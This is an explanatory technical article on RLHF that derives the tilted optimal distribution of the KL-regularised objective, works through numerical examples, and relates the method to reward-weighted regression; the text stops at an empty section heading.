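# RLHF as reward-weighted regression and variational inference: the optimal distribution and why training does not exactly reach it

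## What does the last stage of RLHF optimise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the larger GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and the release of ChatGPT later made the method widely known. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

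The standard RLHF recipe has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the score of its answers minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. This maximisation problem has a known exact solution, which connects RLHF to two older techniques, variational inference and reward-weighted regression. Variational inference approximates a distribution we cannot sample from with the closest member of a family we can sample from. Reward-weighted regression fits a policy to samples weighted by their reward.

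About 40 contractors worked on the data for InstructGPT. The first stage used about 13,000 training prompts, the reward model used 33,000, and the last stage used 31,000 without human labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely go through the stages only once, since developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The theory of the last stage assumes a single pass with a fixed reward model.

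### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with conditional probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so for each prompt the model is a probability distribution over whole responses. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy, and most RLHF theory treats the entire response as one action.

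The number of possible responses is finite but enormous. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had the model write 24-token continuations. The GPT-2 vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each prompt has about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. We can sample from the model's distribution and compute the probability of any particular response, but we cannot enumerate them all.

RLHF involves two of these distributions. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen language model, usually the product of the first stage. The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, and it normally starts as a copy of the reference model.

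### From preference pairs to a reward

People find it hard to grade text consistently on an absolute scale, so Ziegler and colleagues asked them to choose between responses instead. The usual unit of data is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

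A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these choices into scores. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal rewards the probability is 50%, with a gap of 1 it is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising the loss

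$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the collected pairs. A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds about 2.13.

The formula depends only on differences in reward, so the data don't determine the absolute level. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 101. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, because adding any function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues chose to set the level so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by such an $f(x)$ have the same optimal policy in the last stage, so the ambiguity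 does no harm. The optimal policy is the same because the shift adds $f(x)$ to every policy's expected reward on a prompt.

The scale of the reward, however, does matter. Doubling every reward changes the predicted preferences, and in the last stage it has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient. Penalty coefficients are therefore not directly comparable between papers that scale the reward differently. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their reward to have variance 1.

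The reward used in the last stage is an estimate, made from judgements on which people differ. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### The KL divergence

The penalty in the last stage needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. RLHF uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

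$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over samples from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between a sample's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

The divergence is not symmetric. Suppose that only two responses exist, that the reference model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and that the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

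$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If the policy always answers A, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is only 0.11, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is infinite, because the reference model still sometimes answers B. RLHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its penalty, so the penalty is small when the policy drops a rare response and infinite when the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model could never produce.

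KL divergence also appears in the second stage. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that minimising the reward model's loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the labellers' observed choices and the predicted win probabilities.

### The KL-regularised objective

The quantity that the last stage sets out to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

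The outer average is over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$. Inside it, the first term is the expected reward of responses sampled from the policy, so the distribution of responses changes as the policy changes. The second term subtracts the divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a positive coefficient $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ gives reward more weight relative to the divergence.

The two-response example shows the trade. Let A have reward 0 and B reward 1, with the reference model still at 0.9 and 0.1.

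| Policy's probability of B | Expected reward | KL from the reference model | J with beta = 0.5 | J with beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the even split scores higher than either leaving the policy unchanged or switching entirely to B, and the maximum is at a probability of about 0.45 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the maximum is at a probability above 0.999 for B.

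In practice, training estimates the divergence from sampled responses instead of summing over all possible ones. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples, so $\beta$ times this log-ratio is subtracted from the reward of each sampled response. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the log-ratio is a sum of per-token terms. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly defines the penalty over whole responses and implements it with sampled per-token log-ratios. The modified reward is unusual because it contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes during training even when the reward model does not.

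Some real systems depart from $J$. Ouyang and colleagues trained the default InstructGPT model to maximise $J$ plus a term for the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, which they added to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, 10 nats for one task and 6 for another.

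### What happens without the penalty

When $\beta$ is zero, the objective is just the expected reward. Any probability on a lower-reward response reduces this expectation, so the maximiser puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie for highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search, so it is not caused by a bad reward or poor exploration. They grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for example to measure the model's uncertainty.

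Ziegler and colleagues saw this failure when they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books so that a classifier of product reviews would rate the text as positive. Without a penalty, the trained model continued quite different passages with the same string of repeated words, which the classifier rated as 99.97% likely to be positive. The distribution had collapsed, and the reward was wrong for text so unlike the reviews the classifier had learned from. A second run helps to separate these problems. It replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which favours variety but makes no reference to natural language. The output became somewhat more varied but was still gibberish, so spreading the probability out was not enough. Unlike the entropy bonus, the penalty ties the policy to a model of ordinary text. The paper gives three reasons for using it: it preserves variety, it keeps the policy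 within the range where the reward is valid, and for these tasks it supplies the coherence that the labellers were never asked to judge.

Much recent training for mathematical reasoning nevertheless omits the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both do so to encourage exploration. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only whether the final answer is correct, which a policy can exploit less easily than a learned score. Many responses tie for the top reward in that setting, so every distribution over correct responses maximises the expected reward. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective applies to training with a penalty and does not describe these systems.

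### Ways of pursuing the objective

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes tokens more probable where the outcome was better than expected and less probable where it was worse. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected outcome, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to move the policy far on any one batch.

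*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model or fresh samples during training. It fits the policy to the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. The exact solution of the objective justifies this substitution.

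Weighted supervised fine-tuning is the closest to ordinary language-model training. One collects responses, scores them, and fits the policy to them by maximum likelihood, giving more weight to responses with higher reward. *DeepSeekMath* includes a simple version, rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps responses with correct answers (weight one) and discards the rest (weight zero).

*DeepSeekMath* writes the update of each of these procedures as a sum of gradients of log-probabilities, each with its own coefficient. The procedures differ in where the responses come from (the current policy or an earlier, fixed model) and in how the reward sets the coefficient. Sharing this form does not guarantee that they lead to the same final policy.

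The objective has only one exact maximiser, the reference distribution reweighted by the exponentiated reward. The formula alone does not provide a model that one can run, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as formidable to compute when there are many responses. In their experiment with the review classifier, however, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate how much reward the exact solution would earn, and they compared PPO with it. After two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO still earned well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Since training can stop short of the optimum, the question is what distribution these methods actually produce.

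## Which distribution maximises the KL-regularised objective?

For each prompt $x$, exactly one distribution maximises $J$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The tilted distribution maximises the objective. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by the sum of these products over all responses so that the probabilities sum to one. That sum, $Z$, is called the partition function and equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over samples from the reference model. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, write the exponent as $\beta r$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.

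### The derivation

We can treat each prompt separately. $J$ is an average over prompts, and if the policy may be any distribution at all, the choice for one prompt does not restrict the choice for another. Leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

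$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominators sum to $Z$ instead of one. Each denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Substituting this and taking $\log Z$ out of the sum completes the KL:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser and the maximum is $\beta \log Z$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in this way. Subtracting $J(\pi)$ from the maximum gives the objective-gap identity:

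$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

With many prompts, both sides of the identity become averages over prompts. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity by rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ to get $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ and substituting this into $J$.

The gap is a KL divergence because the penalty is also a KL divergence. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) covers other convex penalties, for which the gap is a Bregman divergence, the height of a convex curve at one point above the tangent line drawn at another.

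### An example with four responses

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses and that $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1.108 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 1.004 | 0.293 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.428$. Expected reward rises from 0.75 under the reference model to 1.763 under the tilted distribution, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.531. The maximum of $J$ is therefore 1.763 − 0.531 = 1.232, which equals $\log 3.428$. D has the highest reward, but C is the most likely response. D's extra unit of reward multiplies its probability relative to C by only 2.7, and C is three times as likely as D under the reference model.

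We can now check the identity on some other policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the reference model | J | KL(policy ‖ tilted distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.482 |
| 0.25 for each response | 1.50 | 0.311 | 1.189 | 0.043 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.763 | 0.531 | 1.232 | 0 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 1.228 |

The last two columns add up to 1.232 in every row. The policy that always answers D earns the highest possible reward but scores below the untrained reference model.

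### From lost objective to distance

A policy's shortfall from the maximum determines its divergence from the optimum exactly. In most optimisation problems it would not, since a very different solution may score nearly as well. The uniform policy falls short by 0.043, so its divergence from $\pi^*$ is 0.043 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of responses differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.147 here. The largest actual difference is 0.116.

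*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that reward minus the KL penalty is a sensible score for comparing trained models, because it ranks them by their divergence from the optimum. If two policies trained with the same reward, reference model and $\beta$ differ in $J$ by 0.2, their divergences from $\pi^*$ differ by $0.2/\beta$, whatever the value of $Z$. Computing a single policy's divergence requires $\log Z$, and Cheng and colleagues show that the usual sample estimate of $\log Z$ is too low on average.

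How far a policy is from the optimum depends on $\beta$ as well as on the shortfall in the objective. With $\beta = 1$, a shortfall of 0.05 means a divergence of 0.05 nats, so the policy is close to the optimum. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same shortfall means a divergence of 5 nats, and the policy may produce quite different text from the optimal one.

The identity also holds for policies that a network can represent, even when $\pi^*$ is not among them. Maximising $J$ over the network's parameters then selects the representable policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, as in variational inference.

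Applied to the reference model itself, the identity gives the total improvement available. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, writes it as

$$\beta \log Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

In the example, this is 0.75 + 0.482. The maximum also equals the expected reward under $\pi^*$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reward gained at the optimum is therefore $\beta$ times the sum of the two divergences, or 0.482 + 0.531 = 1.013.

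### What the tilt changes

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Only the difference in reward enters, so the arbitrary level of the reward model's scores drops out.

At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio they had under the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution supplies the training signal. Self-distillation's optimum can widen the probability gap between a common correct answer and a rare one. In the paper's toy problem, two separate blocks of 25 actions out of 100 earned the reward. GRPO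 with any positive KL penalty kept both blocks, while self-distillation collapsed onto one.

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to one for every response, so $\pi^*$ stays near the reference model. In the example, $\beta = 10$ raises the expected reward only from 0.75 to 0.83. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the response with the highest reward, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of D exceeds 0.999. If several responses tie for the highest reward, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference distribution restricted to them, whereas without the penalty any distribution over them would be optimal.

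Reference probabilities still matter a great deal at realistic settings. In their main experiments on mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues used $\beta = 0.2$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Relative to an answer with reward 0, tilting multiplies a correct answer's reference probability by $e^5 \approx 148$. If wrong answers get reward 0 and the reference model solves a problem once in ten attempts, samples from the tilted distribution are correct 94% of the time. If the reference model solves it once in a thousand attempts, they are correct 13% of the time.

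A hard constraint is a limiting case, with reward 0 for acceptable responses and minus infinity for the rest. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then one or zero for any $\beta$, and $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution conditioned on acceptability. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse, sentences with curses drop to probability zero and all others keep their relative probabilities. $Z$ is the probability that the reference model produces an acceptable response, and the divergence from the reference model is $-\log Z$. If only C and D were acceptable, they would have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence would be $\log 5 \approx 1.61$.

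If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimal distribution does too, however high the reward, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. As *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes, giving such a response any probability incurs an infinite penalty, which makes $J$ minus infinity. Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare. But very small probabilities have much the same effect, because if the rewards span a range $R$, the factor is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 20 in the example. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that a method with this kind of target can only preserve or reweight the kinds of output already present in its frozen reference.

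The tilt can also change features of the text that the reward model was never meant to score. For any feature $g(y)$, such as length or the presence of an apology, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

If B and D happen to contain an apology, the share of responses that contain one rises from 35% to 53%. The direction of the change depends on the covariance between containing an apology and the exponentiated reward, so a few high-reward responses can determine it.

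### The same distribution, one token at a time

To generate text from $\pi^*$, we need its next-token probabilities. Let $s$ be the prompt together with the response so far, and define its soft value as

$$F(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

The expectation is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Before the first token, $F$ equals $\beta \log Z$, and after the last one it equals the reward. The probability of a next token $a$ under $\pi^*$ is the total tilted probability of all responses that begin with $s$ and then $a$, divided by the total for all responses that begin with $s$. The factors that these totals share cancel, which leaves

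$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{(F(sa) - F(s))/\beta}$$

where $sa$ is the text after adding $a$. A token becomes more likely if it raises the soft value and less likely if it lowers it. Over a whole response the changes in soft value add up to $r - \beta \log Z$, as *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) shows, so the token probabilities multiply to the original formula.

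Soft value differs from ordinary expected reward. Suppose that each of the four responses has two tokens, that A and D begin with "Yes", and that B and C begin with "No". The reference model starts with "Yes" 55% of the time. The expected reward is 0.27 after "Yes" and 1.33 after "No". The soft values are much closer, at 1.01 and 1.45, because exponentiating gives extra weight to the small chance of reaching D. The tilted distribution starts with "Yes" 43.9% of the time. Using expected reward instead of soft value would lower this to 29.7% and reduce $J$ by 0.042.

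This substitution is tempting, since expected reward is easier to learn. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) scores partial responses by their expected reward under the reference model and penalises drift one token at a time. The paper acknowledges that this formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF. Zhang proves that targets built one token at a time from ordinary expected values multiply to the tilted distribution only in a special case. (Zhang measures drift from the model that generated the training data, but the algebra is the same.)

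The token-level formula also shows why $\pi^*$ is hard to sample from. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts two ways of specifying a distribution over text. An ordinary language model normalises its probabilities at each token, which takes only a sum over the vocabulary. An energy-based model assigns an unnormalised weight to each whole sequence, and its normalising constant is a sum over all sequences. The tilted distribution is specified in the second way. We can easily compute the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ of a finished response. But sampling the first token from $\pi^*$ requires the soft value of every candidate, and in the 24-token task of Ziegler and colleagues each candidate has about $10^{108}$ continuations.

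Rejection sampling does not require computing the soft values. It draws a complete response from the reference model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The kept responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. In the example, 17% of draws are kept. As $\beta$ shrinks, the average number of draws per kept response approaches one over the reference probability of the best responses. If that probability is one in a billion, each kept response takes about a billion draws.

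The formula needs a further correction for models that use tools. Suppose a model calls a tool that flips a fair coin, and the model earns a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With $\beta = 1$, tilting the whole record of the episode would raise the probability of heads to 73%, but the model has no influence over the coin. The formula would give a maximum of 0.62 for $J$, while the best achievable value is 0.5. Zhang keeps the tool's probabilities fixed, taking the exponential average only over the model's own tokens and an ordinary average over the tool's outputs.

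### When rewards are normally distributed

Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ then has a standard closed form, which gives

$$\beta \log Z = m + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

Multiplying a normal density by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves its variance unchanged, so the reward gain at the optimum is $s^2/\beta$. The maximum of $J$ exceeds $m$ by only half as much, and the penalty accounts for the other half. Dividing the penalty by $\beta$ gives the divergence, and eliminating $\beta$ gives the gain in terms of the divergence:

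$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \frac{s^2}{\beta} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If the rewards for each prompt were normally distributed under the reference model with variance 1, halving $\beta$ would double the optimal distribution's gain in mean reward over the reference model and quadruple its KL divergence from that model. At a divergence of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used for one task, $\beta$ would be about 0.22 and the gain about 4.5.

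*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related limit on the reward gain of any policy. If the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$. When rewards are normally distributed, the tilted distribution reaches this limit.

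Measurements from real training show a similar curve. Korbak and colleagues cite, without explaining it, a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout RLHF training. The Gaussian formula has the same shape, but it describes the optima for different values of $\beta$. A training run uses one value of $\beta$ and passes through policies that need not be optimal for any value, so the match is suggestive at best.

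For other reward distributions, the formulas are accurate only when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the rewards. The four-response example has a reward variance of 0.79. At $\beta = 10$, the formula predicts a gain of 0.079, and the true gain is 0.082. At $\beta = 1$, it predicts 0.79, but the true gain is 1.01. The prediction is too low because the rewards are skewed, with high values rare. At $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts a gain of 7.9 and a divergence of 39 nats, but the gain cannot exceed 2.25, the difference between D's reward and the average, and the divergence cannot exceed 3 nats.

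## What is reward-weighted regression, and where does it lead when repeated?

Each round of reward-weighted regression weights samples from the current policy by an increasing function of their reward, then fits a new policy to the weighted samples by maximum likelihood. If the samples come from the reference model and the weights are $e^{r/\beta}$, the best possible fit is the tilted distribution, so one round solves the KL-regularised problem. But the method was designed to run for many rounds, each starting from the newest policy, and the result is then different from the tilted distribution.

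### From payoffs to robot arms

The idea goes back to the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton proposed in 1989. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, identified conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to increase the average return, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Ordinary gradient ascent guarantees this only for small enough steps. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a 1977 method for fitting statistical models in which some variables are unobserved. The E-step of EM computes a distribution over the unobserved variables under the current model, and the M-step refits the model by maximum likelihood as if that distribution were data.

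The name comes from Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007). They wanted a robot arm to learn which motor commands produce a desired movement of its hand. Many commands produce the same movement, and the reward favoured those closest to a default behaviour. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods too slow for learning on a running robot, and random search too erratic for a physical machine. Regression was fast and changed the policy smoothly.

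For sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with non-negative rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the two steps are

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad \pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i)$$

When the policy is a normal distribution around a linear function of the state, as in the robot experiments, the second step is weighted least squares, which has a closed-form solution. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned commands almost identical to the analytical optimum in about two hours of real-time training. An arm with seven degrees of freedom trained for about six hours and followed its target path nearly as well, although its commands were further from optimal.

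In the four-response example, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the products of reference probability and reward are 0, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15, which sum to 0.75. One round with weights proportional to reward therefore gives probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Expected reward rises from 0.75 to 1.80, slightly more than the 1.763 of the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$. But A now has zero probability. The KL divergence from the reference model is also higher, at 0.785 instead of 0.531, so $J$ is 1.015, below its maximum of 1.232.

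### Why expected reward cannot fall

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, and let

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)}{R(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

This is the weighted distribution that the second step tries to match. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It follows that

$$\log R(\pi) = \log \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)\, r(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)\, r(y)}{q(y)}$$

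for any policy $\pi$. (Responses with zero reward contribute nothing to $R$, so the sums leave them out.) If $\pi$ is the old policy, the fraction equals $R(\pi_{\text{old}})$ for every response, and the two sides are equal. The right-hand side depends on $\pi$ only through $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi(y)$, the weighted log-likelihood. Raising the likelihood thus raises a lower bound that started at the old expected reward, and the new expected reward must be at least as high as the bound. In the example, the bound guarantees an expected reward of 1.64 after one round, and the actual value is 1.80.

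The guarantee holds whenever the new policy increases the weighted likelihood, even if it doesn't match $q$, so it covers neural networks that cannot represent $q$ and fits that stop early. But the weighted likelihood must be averaged over the whole distribution. A sample of 20 responses from the reference model has a 36% chance of missing D, the best response. The closest fit to a sample without D gives D zero probability, and no later round can bring it back.

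If the policy can be any distribution, the new policy equals $q$ and the gain has an exact formula:

$$R(\pi_{\text{new}}) - R(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(r)}{R(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

In the example, this is 0.7875/0.75 = 1.05. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) uses the same variance argument for tasks with many successive actions. Improvement stops only when everything the policy still does earns the same return.

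### Why the weights became exponential

Weights proportional to reward depend on the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to every reward in the example leaves the variance unchanged but raises the average from 0.75 to 10.75, so the gain from one round drops from 1.05 to 0.07. According to Štrupl and colleagues, Dayan and Hinton had already observed this kind of slowdown. Dependence on the reward's level would be a serious defect in RLHF, because preference data don't determine that level. Negative rewards are also a problem, because $q$ is then not a probability distribution.

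Peters and Schaal had rewards with no lower limit, so adding a constant could not make them all positive. They passed the rewards through an exponential function and refitted its scale in every round, which made learning about four times faster in a one-dimensional test problem. (Their printed formula, $\tau e^{-\tau r}$, decreases in $r$, which makes sense if $r$ is a cost.) With exponential weights, adding a constant to every reward also has no effect, because the tilted distribution depends only on differences in reward.

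With exponential weights, however, Jensen's inequality guarantees only that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ cannot fall, and this average can rank policies differently from average reward. Peters and Schaal required a transformation that leaves the best policy unchanged, and they assumed that an increasing one would do so. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always earns 1, while the second earns 2 with probability one third and otherwise nothing. The first has the higher expected reward, 1 against 2/3. If each reward $r$ becomes $3^r$, the averages are 3 and 11/3, so the second action ranks higher.

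The coin-flipping tool described earlier causes the same problem, which comes from randomness in the reward. A reward model in RLHF gives each finished response a fixed score, so the response with the highest $r$ also has the highest $e^{r/\beta}$. Reweighting exactly with $e^{r/\beta}$ also never lowers the expected reward, since it moves probability towards higher rewards. This guarantee doesn't hold for a network that cannot represent the reweighted distribution, and training may then lower the average reward while raising the chance of a few very high scores.

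### Three ways of staying close to the data

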